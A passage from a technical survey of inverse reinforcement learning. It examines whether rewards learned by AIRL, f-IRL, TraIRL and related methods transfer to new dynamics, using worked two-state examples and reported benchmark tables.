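where ε is the model's error and R_max is the largest possible reward. This doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the closer reward. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.9, 16 states and ε = 0.01, it allows a difference of 1.44 times R_max.

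### When the true reward depends on actions

So far we have assumed that the true reward is state-only. Suppose instead that moving reduces the expert's reward by 0.5 in the two-state example. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal expert moves from L to R 65 per cent of the time and stays in R 84 per cent of the time. Under a state-only reward, these two probabilities would have to be equal, because the expert can reach the same states from L and R. The choices in L imply a reward gap of 0.70 between the states, and the choices in R imply a gap of 1.81, so no state-only reward fits both.

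If the expert starts in L, an algorithm restricted to state-only rewards matches the expert's discounted visits to R with a gap of 1.41, although the true gap is 1. The expert tends to stay in R partly because leaving is penalised, but the algorithm attributes this to a stronger preference for R. The learned policy goes to R 78 per cent of the time from either state. This is a compromise that matches the expert's total discounted visits to R but not its probability of going there from L or from R.

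Here the data are inconsistent with the restriction. In general, |S| − 1 unknowns must satisfy |S|(|A| − 1) equations, so an environment with 16 states and 4 actions provides 33 independent checks if the unknowns are identifiable. If the checks fail by more than sampling error, either the reward is not state-only or the expert is not soft-optimal.

But passing the checks doesn't prove that the true reward is state-only. If the expert's true reward were 0.9 for each arrival in R, a state-only reward would still fit the behaviour perfectly, and we would conclude that the expert likes being in R. Every state-only reward has action-dependent equivalents of this kind, so we need some other reason to believe the restriction.

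Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmark suggests how much the restriction can cost in practice. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Random policy | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, unrestricted | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 1,089.3 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 988.4 | 891.9 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

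The restriction lowers the score on every task, but only slightly on Pendulum and Swimmer. By the printed figures, the state-only version scores lower than the random policy on Half-Cheetah. The random policy's score may be missing a minus sign, since random movements should produce little forward progress and incur a penalty for motor commands. With a minus sign, the state-only version's score would be 67 per cent of the way from the random policy's score to the expert's.

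The benchmark measures only how well the learned policy does on the original task, not how accurate either reward is. The unrestricted reward can score well by encoding the expert's policy, while a state-only reward could score worse even if it correctly describes where the robot should go.

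## Does the recovered reward work under new dynamics?

A reward is more useful than a copied policy only if an agent can still use it after the environment changes. To test this, researchers learn a reward in one environment, change the dynamics, and train a new policy on the learned reward without new demonstrations. They then score that policy with the true reward, which they withheld from the learning algorithm.

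### Why shaping stops cancelling

Suppose an algorithm has learned a shaped version of the true reward r(s) and stores it as a function of state and action. The potential of the next state then enters as an average under the training dynamics P:

r̂(s,a) = r(s) + γE_P[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

In the telescoping proof, the reward adds Φ of a state when the agent enters it and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves, so the terms cancel. If the dynamics change to P', the reward still adds Φ of the state where the action used to lead, but it subtracts Φ of the state the agent actually reached, so the terms no longer cancel.

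To see what remains, add and subtract the average potential under the new dynamics:

r̂(s,a) = r(s) + [γE_P'[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)] + γ·(E_P[Φ(s')] − E_P'[Φ(s')]).

The term in square brackets is ordinary shaping for the new dynamics, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The last term is a spurious reward for actions that led to states with higher potential under the old dynamics than they do under the new ones. In the log-policy reward, Φ is the expert's value function, so the agent gets extra reward for actions that used to lead to high-value states but no longer do.

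The harm depends on the size of the change. Suppose the change shifts at most a share δ of any action's probability to other next states, and Φ differs by at most B between any two states. The spurious term is then at most γδB in either direction. Compared with the best policy, an agent that maximises the return of r̂ loses at most

2γδB/(1 − γ)

of true return.

A reward that takes the next state as an input, such as 0.9 for each arrival in R, avoids the problem. It arises if the algorithm instead attaches the 0.9 to the actions that led to R during training.

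### Exchanging the two actions

Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in the two-state example, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The true reward is still 1 in R and 0 in L. The compatible rewards have one free parameter, d, which is 1 for the true reward. After the swap, their values are as follows.

| State and action | New destination | Reward |
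|---|---|---|
| L, stay | R | 0 |
| L, move | L | 0.9 − 0.9d |
| R, stay | L | 0.9 + 0.1d |
| R, move | R | d |

In both states, the agent now earns 0.9·(1 − d) more for going to L than for going to R. Both states also offer the same two destinations, so V(R) − V(L) = d, as in training. Going to R therefore gains 0.9·d in future value and gives up 0.9·(1 − d) immediately, a net advantage of 0.9·(2d − 1). With λ = 1, the probability of going to R is

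σ(γ(2d − 1)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

The next table applies this to the rewards the regularisers select. The last column shows the true return of an agent that starts in L after the exchange.

| Learned reward | d | Goes to R in training | Goes to R after the exchange | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only | 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 6.40 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.448 | 0.711 | 0.476 | 4.29 |
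| Log-policy | 0 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 2.60 |
| Constant | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.50 |

The first three rewards produce identical behaviour in training, so they score the same on any imitation measure. After the exchange, the reward with the smallest sum of squares and the log-policy reward do worse than the constant reward, which contains no information about the expert.

An agent that maximises return alone goes to R if d is above ½ and to L if d is below ½. The least-squares choice of d is always below ½, so an agent with that reward stays in L forever and gets a true return of 0, although 9 is possible. This loss of 9 is close to the 9.9 that the general bound allows here.

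The log-policy reward, r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s), fails under new dynamics because training a new agent on it with the same entropy weight λ gives the same result as copying the expert's policy. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations under any dynamics, and the soft-optimal policy is always π_E.

### Smaller changes

Exchanging the actions is an extreme change. Suppose instead that each action has the opposite effect with probability ε, so that ε = 0 is the training environment and ε = 1 is the full exchange. The action that used to lead to R now has an advantage of

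0.9·(1 − 2ε)·d + 0.9·(1 − d) = 0.9·(1 − 2εd).

With ε = 0.1, the soft-optimal agent picks this action 67 per cent of the time under the true reward, 69 per cent under the least-squares reward and 71 per cent under the log-policy reward. An experiment with such a mild change could easily miss the difference.

An agent that maximises return should switch to the other action when ε passes ½. With a reward from the compatible family and a positive d, it switches at ε = 1/(2d), which is correct only when d = 1. For d = 0.448 this threshold is above 1, so the agent never switches. For d = 2 it is 0.25, so the agent switches too early. The d = 2 reward would still do well after a full exchange, sending a soft-optimal agent to R 94 per cent of the time, so one successful transfer test doesn't show that a reward is correct.

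### AIRL's transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. The simplest used their random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and the agent always started in another. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant there, so its reward leads to the right policy under any new transitions. The action-dependent version recovered a shaped reward, and the shaping can mislead the agent in any state if the new transition matrices are unrelated to the old ones.

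In the second setting, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test.

In the third setting, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reports that this made the disabled joints about 150 times as hard to move. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

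For the maze and the ant, Fu and colleagues trained every method with TRPO and averaged the results over five runs. They applied GAIL's policy to the new environment without retraining. The trajectory-based method is their implementation of the whole-trajectory discriminator that AIRL replaced.

| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based, action-dependent reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
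| Trajectory-based, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two versions of AIRL use the same learning method and optimiser, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence for the state-only restriction. The restriction raises the score by 22 points in the maze and by 172 on the ant. The action-dependent reward does about as well as the copied policy in the maze and only slightly better on the ant, roughly as we would expect if it is close to the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues observed that in the maze, the action-dependent reward encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

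In the maze, the state-only reward closes 98 per cent of the gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but on the ant it closes only about half. The remaining gap could come from errors in the reward or from the difficulty of optimising it.

The state-only restriction is not enough by itself. The trajectory-based method also failed with a state-only reward, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to its poor performance even in the original environment. They also made AIRL's reward term linear in their continuous-control experiments, so the restriction might help to a different degree with a more flexible reward.

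Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a different regulariser to AIRL, based on empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over its own future. They compared it with both versions of AIRL on an ant with two disabled front legs. They report that policies trained on their reward nearly reached the expert's score in all five trials, and conclude that the reward is near-optimal. That conclusion may be too strong, since a reward that produces a good score on one altered body could fail on another.

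### State-only rewards without AIRL

If the restriction explains AIRL's success, state-only rewards learned in other ways should also transfer. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that adjusts a state-only reward so that the soft-optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Unlike AIRL, the method has no separate network for the shaping term. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues argue from Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 that the learned reward equals the true reward up to a constant, so their guarantee has the same gap for random transitions as the theorem.

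On the disabled ant, their method scored 141.1, a maximum-entropy method with a state-only reward scored 145.5, and AIRL scored 130.3. All three learn a state-only reward in different ways, so their similar scores support the view that restricting the reward to states matters more than the adversarial training.

But the comparison is not fully controlled. The scores for AIRL and the true reward, 130.3 and 315.5, are identical to Fu and colleagues' and were probably copied from them. If so, the optimisers differ as well as the rewards, because Fu and colleagues trained with TRPO and Ni and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC). The table also lists GAIL's maze score, −29.9, as its score on the ant.

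Ni and colleagues built their own version of AIRL, using SAC and a neural network for the reward, but couldn't get it to work even after what they describe as "tremendous tuning". It reached at most 1 per cent of the expert's return on three of four standard tasks, including the intact ant, and 19 per cent on the fourth, HalfCheetah.

They also trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward in the original environment, a useful check that transfer experiments often omit. With their method, the new policies reached between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return on four tasks. With AIRL's reward for HalfCheetah, the new policy reached −3 per cent, worse than the policy AIRL had trained alongside the reward. A reward that fails this check is likely to fail under new dynamics too, but the change in dynamics would not be the cause.

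A learned reward can also help with a new task without having to be correct. In another experiment, an agent in a square room had to find a difficult goal despite distracting rewards. Ni and colleagues used a learned reward r_prior as a potential:

r(s,a,s') = r_task(s,a,s') + w·(γr_prior(s') − r_prior(s)),

where w is a weight. They had learned r_prior from an imaginary expert that spreads its time evenly over the room, so r_prior was higher further from the starting corner. SAC did poorly without this addition and better with it. Because the potential uses the state that the agent actually reaches, errors in r_prior can slow down learning but can't change which policy is best for the task.

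### The optimiser

The score of a transferred reward also depends on the algorithm that trains the new policy. Arnob trained SAC on the disabled ant's true reward and averaged 1,089 over ten runs, compared with 315.5 for TRPO in Fu and colleagues' experiment. If the two environments and scoring rules are the same, changing the optimiser added 774 points with the same reward, more than four times the gain from AIRL's state-only restriction. In that case, 315.5 was well below the best possible score, and comparing the state-only rewards with it makes them look better than they should.

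Arnob then used SAC inside AIRL. SAC is an off-policy algorithm, so it also learns from data collected by earlier versions of the policy and needs less new experience. To choose a version of the method, Arnob compared state-only and action-dependent rewards, and trained the policy either on AIRL's usual f − log π or on the reward term g alone. In a single run on the intact ant, training on a state-only g alone did best.

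With this version, the agent reached the goal in the altered maze, but its results varied widely between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the particular changes to the ant's legs may have suited the original AIRL, and doesn't conclude that transfer is impossible with SAC.

The method makes the failure hard to interpret. Leaving out the shaping term doesn't matter in principle, since shaping doesn't change the best policy. But without −log π, the only entropy term is SAC's own, and its weight may differ from the one implied by AIRL's discriminator. The discriminator also compares the expert with data from older policies but uses the current policy's action probabilities.

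A single choice between two actions shows the effect of this mismatch. Suppose the expert and the current policy both pick the better action 71.1 per cent of the time, but half of the stored data comes from an earlier policy that tossed a coin. The better action then makes up only 60.6 per cent of the stored data, and the best f favours it by

2 × 0.9 − log(0.606/0.394) ≈ 1.37

instead of 0.9. Fu and colleagues also trained their discriminator on data from earlier policies, but only from the previous 20 rounds.

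The new policy in Arnob's experiments also started from the policy learned in the original environment, and that earlier policy explored little. Starting each maze episode from a random point along an expert's path improved the results and made them more consistent, as did building the policy from eight component policies instead of one network. Neither change altered the reward, so at least part of the poor performance came from policy training. But starting along an expert's path also gives the agent information about the expert's behaviour, so this variant is a weaker test of the reward.

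### PPO in the source, SAC in the target

The study *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separated the two roles of the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues used either proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or SAC to train AIRL in the source environment, and either PPO or SAC to train a new policy on the learned reward in the target environment. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. They tested all four combinations on five transfers:

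- from the maze with the opening on the right to the one with it on the left
- from that same source maze to a more complicated one
- from a maze of intermediate difficulty to the complicated one
- from the intact ant to the disabled ant
- from the intact ant to one with legs twice as long.

The baselines were a copied policy, a random policy, another off-policy method and SAC trained on the true reward. Learning the reward with PPO in the source environment and then training the new policy with SAC in the target environment worked best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. In the first maze, using PPO for both steps worked well. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm then trained the new policy.

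To rule out a lucky choice of reward, they also trained new policies on the final reward and on each of five random snapshots of the reward from the last million steps of training. They describe the results as consistently satisfactory. Each transfer curve is based on five runs.

This design varies the source and target algorithms one at a time. With the reward learned by PPO, switching the target algorithm from PPO to SAC improves the result, so the target optimiser matters. With SAC as the target algorithm, switching the source algorithm from SAC to PPO also improves the result, so the source optimiser affects the reward itself. The experiments don't compare a state-only reward with an action-dependent one, so they don't test the state-only restriction.

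The success on the ant with longer legs contrasts with an earlier result. In *oIRL* (2020), where an ant had to crawl sideways, the AIRL baseline scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice as long. The tasks differ in direction and possibly in other details, so the optimiser may not fully explain the different results.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of AIRL, one using PPO and the other SAC, on four standard imitation tasks. The SAC version learned faster and came closer to the expert, but its rewards transferred worse. As in the two-state example, choosing a method by its imitation score would have meant choosing the less useful reward. They also gave the SAC version several policy updates for each discriminator update, so its faster learning may not be due to SAC alone.

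### Why does SAC learn a worse reward?

One of the group's two explanations, given in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al.), is that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a term in the reward that depends on the policy. In the two-state example, this effect seems too small to explain a failed transfer. An extra entropy weight of 1 raises the state-only reward gap only from 1 to 1.27. After the actions are swapped, a soft-optimal agent with this reward goes to R 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent under the true reward. In a larger environment, the term could differ between states and distort the reward more.

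Fu and colleagues' settings may be further evidence against this explanation. They report an entropy weight of 1.0 for the maze and 0.1 for the ant. If these weights applied to a bonus on top of the entropy already in f − log π, the extra bonus didn't prevent almost perfect transfer in the maze.

A later paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead attributes the problem to the variance of off-policy training. Zhang and colleagues argue that PPO recovers the reward more accurately because its data always come from the current policy, whereas SAC's stored data introduce a mismatch. In the target environment the reward is fixed, so reusing data is an advantage. This explanation fits the results for all four combinations, and the example with half-outdated data shows one way a mismatch can distort the reward.

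The experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right, because PPO and SAC differ both in the entropy bonus and in how they use old data. Testing an off-policy algorithm without the bonus would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues tried one, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), but its gradients vanished and it didn't imitate the expert well enough for a useful comparison.

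The experiments show that a better optimiser can fix the failed transfers in these five cases. They don't establish Zhang and colleagues' broader claim that the AIRL framework itself is not responsible for failed transfers, because no optimiser can recover a preference that the expert's choices don't reveal.

### Features and unfamiliar states

Even a state-only reward can depend on the wrong parts of the state. An ant's state includes its leg joint angles as well as its body's position and speed. The expert's legs move in a regular pattern as it runs, so a flexible reward network could partly reward that pattern instead of forward movement. This would do little harm in training but would mislead an ant whose legs no longer work.

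*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) addresses this by learning which features to use. Its method, TraIRL, takes demonstrations from at least two related environments, such as ants with different pairs of legs disabled. It aims to learn a reward from features the environments share, such as torso movement, so that the reward can also be used for an ant with a new pair of legs disabled.

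The method has three parts. A variational autoencoder compresses each state into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the original state from them. The source environments share one encoder but have separate decoders, so the encoder can capture what the environments have in common. A discriminator then estimates the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's compressed states, which also pushes the encoder to keep features that distinguish good behaviour from bad. Finally, a separate network is trained to produce a reward on the compressed states that moves the learner's distribution towards the expert's. The encoder stays fixed during each reward update.

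Gui and Doshi report that their rewards produced successful policies in new versions of several simulated tasks, including tasks where a robot assists a person. All the rewards in these experiments are state-only, so they test the features more than that restriction. They also don't isolate the effect of the features, because the method learns from more than one environment, which can rule out more rewards than a single environment can.

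AIRL has a transfer guarantee for deterministic environments that satisfy the decomposability condition, so the criticism that the transfer claims for AIRL and f-IRL have no theoretical guarantees is too strong. The criticism that the learned rewards can't train new policies from scratch conflicts with Ni and colleagues' results, where policies trained this way reached at least 82 per cent of the expert's return.

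TraIRL's theory also has a weak point, because its definition of a transferable reward doesn't involve training a policy on that reward in the target environment. A reward counts as transferable if the policy it produces in the source environment visits compressed states about as often as the optimal policy does in the target environment. In the two-state example, the expert visits R equally often before and after the actions are exchanged. If the definition covered action-dependent rewards, every compatible reward would therefore count as transferable, including the log-policy reward. TraIRL avoids this particular case by using only state-based rewards.

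Gui and Doshi also argue that their compressed states satisfy decomposability, and give an example where the condition fails for the original states but holds for the compressed ones. But their training objective has no term that measures which states can follow which, so training may produce features that satisfy the condition but doesn't ensure it.

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (*BC-IRL*, 2023) trained rewards on tasks such as moving a point to the centre of a plane, then tested them with unfamiliar starting points and goals. Earlier methods overfitted to the demonstrations and didn't generalise. Changing the dynamics can cause the same problem, because it often takes the agent into states the expert never visited. In Fu and colleagues' maze, for example, the expert always passed the wall on the left, so the demonstrations contained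 no direct evidence about the positions on the right. The rewards there depended on the learner's own exploration and on how the reward function generalised to new positions.

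## Can an explicit prior or a second environment do better?

In most of the methods so far, the choice among compatible rewards was a side effect of some other decision. A modeller can make that choice deliberately by stating which rewards are plausible and searching only among those, or by collecting demonstrations in a second environment, where rewards that predicted the same behaviour in the first may predict different behaviour.

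### Rewards that rarely change

For fixed-length tasks whose reward may change during the task, Shehab and colleagues' first prior is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Among the reward sequences that explain the expert's behaviour, their method selects one with the fewest switches.

Problems of this kind are usually hard to solve exactly, but here a greedy algorithm works. It starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the expert's choices throughout. When none can, it starts a new interval. This gives the fewest switches because the values that follow an interval don't affect whether a constant reward fits it. If those values change by Φ, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward at every step of the interval restores the same behaviour. (The printed proof changes only the last step, which would make the reward vary within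 the interval, but this repair is enough.)

In the two-state example, this prior can determine d. Suppose the task ends after 50 steps and the true reward is 1 in R throughout. At the last step there is no future reward to consider, so the expert chooses between the two actions with equal probability. A constant reward from the compatible family would give the action that leads to R an advantage of 0.9·(1 − d) at that step, so only d = 1 fits the expert's behaviour.

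But if the expert's true reward is 0.9 for each arrival in R and nothing at the last step, its behaviour is exactly the same. This reward has one switch, so the method returns a constant reward for being in R instead.

The method also needs a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5×5 grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, using ten random reward functions. It found every switch when given the exact policy. It found an average of 1.1 switches with 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 with a million, and needed eight million to find all five. With less data, the algorithm must allow larger errors in the estimated policy, so a simpler reward can fit.

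### Rewards built from a few features

Shehab and colleagues' second prior assumes that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few features, which the method has to find. If we write the reward at each step as a column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise a convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

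This substitute also favours small rewards. In the 50-step example, the constant reward for being in R and the arrival reward that stops at the last step both have rank 1. After we subtract the best constant at each step, their nuclear norms are 7.1 and 6.3 respectively. The nuclear norm therefore favours the arrival reward, while the fewest-switches rule favours the constant one on the same data.

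To test transfer, they learned rewards for an agent that wants to be at home or at a source of water, where the weights on these two goals drift over time. They then computed new policies for two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with "sticky" cells that hold the agent in place 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward; higher is better.

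| Source of the policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Reward whose weights follow a random walk | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy reward, constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copied policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closes 94 per cent of the gap between the copied policy and the true reward in the blocked grid and 73 per cent in the sticky one. Both rival rewards, which are state-only, do worse than copying on the blocked grid. The low-rank reward isn't state-only, so knowledge about how a reward varies over time can sometimes replace a state-only restriction. But the conditions were favourable, because the method received the expert's exact policy and the true reward really did consist of two features.

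### The largest gap over a baseline

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* deals with several imperfect demonstrators. The user declares, for each one, an upper bound on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if it respects all the bounds, and rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Among the feasible rewards, the method picks one that maximises

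Σ r(s,a)·(ρ̄_E(s,a) − ρ_base(s,a)),

where ρ̄_E is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and ρ_base is that of a policy known to be much worse. Both are scaled to add up to 1. The method therefore uses two kinds of knowledge, how good the demonstrators are and what bad behaviour looks like.

We can apply this to the two-state expert, with a coin tosser as the baseline. If we scale the true reward to add up to 1, it is 0.5 for each action in R. The best policy then earns 0.45 and the expert 0.32, so the correct bound is 0.13. With this bound, the method selects a reward of 0.52 for moving out of L and 0.48 for staying in R, because the expert beats the coin tosser by 0.099 under this reward and by only 0.095 under the true one. If we then exchange the two actions, "move" leaves the agent in L but still earns 0.52. An agent that maximises this reward stays in L forever and has a true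 return of 0.

A bound of 0.10 is too tight and excludes the true reward, while a bound of 0.45 is so loose that the method puts the whole reward on staying in R. The paper suggests tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

The choice of baseline also matters, because behaviour that the baseline shows as often as the demonstrators do contributes nothing to the gap. For fine-tuning a language model, the paper recommends using the pretrained model as the baseline. If that model is already as polite as the demonstrators, the objective does not favour rewarding politeness.

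The method is good at combining partial experts. In a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

In the paper's second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance. Neither experiment changed the dynamics, so the results support using the method to learn from imperfect demonstrators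 but do not show that the learned reward transfers to new dynamics.

### Rewards built from barrier functions

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, restrict the reward with an idea from control theory. A barrier function h(s) is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and from every state some action must satisfy

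h(s') − h(s) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 0.1h, for example, an agent at h = 10 may drop to 9 in one step, but an agent at h = 1 only to 0.9. It must slow down as it approaches danger, and if h is already negative it must start to recover.

Vishwakarma and colleagues use the left side of this condition as the learned reward. In Ho and Ermon's framework, this corresponds to a regulariser that is zero for costs of this form and infinite for all others. Proposition 3.2 requires the class of costs to be convex. It is convex when α is linear and the sets of safe and unsafe states are fixed, but it may not be for the neural networks used in practice.

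With α(h) = κh, the restriction turns out to be closely related to AIRL's. We can rewrite the reward as

[h(s') − h(s)/γ] + (κ + 1/γ − 1)·h(s).

The bracket is potential shaping with potential h/γ. This reward therefore has the same optimal policy under any dynamics as a state-only reward proportional to h. So this prior assumes a state-only reward and constrains its sign.

The method has no safety labels to determine the sign, so it treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. This is a reasonable start, but as the learner improves, more states receive both labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues also warn that the method can be too conservative if the demonstrations cover only some of the good strategies. For instance, if every demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left, the learned function may treat passing on the right as dangerous.

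MPAIL is an adversarial method that plans several steps ahead instead of relying only on a trained policy. It was tested on a model car that had to reach a goal around obstacles. The demonstrations came from a room without obstacles, and training took place in simulation with obstacles in random positions.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
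| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier function | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier function eliminated collisions in both cases, although with GAIL the car almost never reached the goal. In a simulated maze, the barrier function reduced MPAIL's collisions from 12 per cent to zero but lowered the average task reward from 0.455 to 0.338. The versions with barrier functions also used a different training loss and different network settings, so the restriction on rewards may not explain the whole improvement.

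### What a second environment adds

All these priors choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Demonstrations from a second environment can provide more information about the expert's reward, provided it is the same in both environments.

In the two-state example, suppose we also watch the expert after swapping the actions, and it still goes to R 71 per cent of the time. Under a reward from the compatible family, the probability of going to R would be σ(0.9·(2d − 1)), which equals 0.711 only if d = 1. So we no longer need to assume that the reward is state-only.

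In general, the rewards compatible with the first environment differ from the true one by f(s) − γE_P[f(s')], and those compatible with the second by g(s) − γE_P'[g(s')], where f and g are any functions of the state. A reward that fits both experts must have both forms, so

f(s) − γE_P[f(s')] = g(s) − γE_P'[g(s')]

for every state and action. If only constant functions f and g solve these equations, the true reward is the only one left, up to a constant. Paul Rolland and colleagues expressed this in 2022 as a condition on the rank of a matrix:

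rank[E − γP, E − γP'] = 2|S| − 1.

Here E is the matrix that assigns each state's value to all of its actions. Each block has |S| columns, which span the shaping directions of one environment. The rank is 2|S| − 1 when the two environments share only the constant direction.

A second environment can help even if its actions change nothing, although alone it would give no information about a state-only reward. Since the actions have no effect, any preference between them must come from the action-dependent part of the reward. In the two-state example this part is 0.9·(1 − d), so an expert who chooses between the actions with equal probability there must have d = 1.

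### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition assumes that we know both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows with a two-state example that this can be misleading. The expert's reward is again 1 in R and 0 in L. In the first environment, every action leads to L with probability 0.75. In the second, this probability is 0.25 for every action except one in L, for which it is slightly higher, 0.25 + β.

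Any positive β satisfies the rank condition. But if β = 0.01, the expert picks the exceptional action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward, −1 in R, would pick it 50.2 per cent of the time. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 50,000 observed choices in L. With less data, an algorithm could return the reversed reward, and an agent that could move freely between the states would avoid the state the expert likes.

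Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how close two sets of shaping directions are. They prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers approximately to any dynamics if the two environments are different enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under that reward.

We can see the effect of the angle in our own example. Suppose that in the second environment each action has the opposite effect with probability ε. If x₁ and x₂ are the log odds of the action that originally led to R in the two environments, then

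d = (x₁ − x₂)/(1.8·ε).

The table gives the standard error of this estimate for 1,000 observed choices in each environment, pooled over both states. The angle is between the non-constant shaping directions.

| ε in the second environment | Angle | Standard error of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.2° | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 42° | 0.10 |
| 1 | 84° | 0.055 |

All four environments satisfy the rank condition, but the first is practically useless. Exchanging the actions gives as much information as collecting about 100 times as much data with actions that fail 10 per cent of the time. So if we can choose the second environment, it helps to change what the actions do as much as possible. Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis called this problem "environment design" in 2022.

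A small angle also has an advantage, because d hardly affects behaviour in a similar environment. We learn little about d there, but an error in d also does little harm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics, and show that the loss equals a divergence between the resulting occupancy measure and the optimal one. With Shannon entropy, this divergence is the discounted total of the KL divergence between the two policies. For the least-squares reward in the two-state example, the loss in reward plus entropy is 0.01 if actions fail 10 per cent of the time, but 1.2 after a full exchange.

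### Costs and hidden assumptions

Unlike a prior, a second environment requires new demonstrations from an expert who can perform the task there, as well as more computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm takes at most on the order of K²/ε̂² steps to find a reward under which all K experts are within ε̂ of optimal. Doubling the number of environments or halving the permitted error quadruples this bound. Each step also uses an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward.

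Using a second environment requires assuming that both experts are soft-optimal for the same reward, but we can test this assumption against the data. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward has 63 unknowns apart from an additive constant, and two policies provide 96 equations, which leaves 33 checks on the assumption. We cannot test the choice between a reward and its shaped version in this way if we have only one environment and no restriction on the reward.

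Still, there are some errors that no check detects. Suppose that after the exchange, the two-state expert goes to R only 61 per cent of the time from either state because of old habits. The estimate is then d = 0.75, and this reward explains the behaviour in both environments perfectly. We would conclude that the expert partly values the actions themselves, when it is just not used to the new controls. The same error would occur if the expert were less careful in one environment than in the other.

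### Learning which features are shared

TraIRL, the method of Gui and Doshi, combines an explicit prior with multiple environments. It learns from several environments and assumes that the reward depends only on features they share. In one experiment, the sources were two versions of HalfCheetah, one with its rear leg disabled and one with its front leg disabled. On the intact robot, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 5,835, compared with 6,420 for an expert. Policies trained on rewards learned from only one source scored 3,159 and 3,352. The version with two sources also had more demonstrations, but the difference in scores is still good evidence that the variety helped.

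Training in more than one environment was not enough by itself. AIRL-ME, which extends AIRL to several environments, learned from the same two sources and scored 3,726. Without the autoencoder that compresses the states, TraIRL scored 1,084 on the intact robot, although its scores on the two source robots fell by less than 10 per cent.

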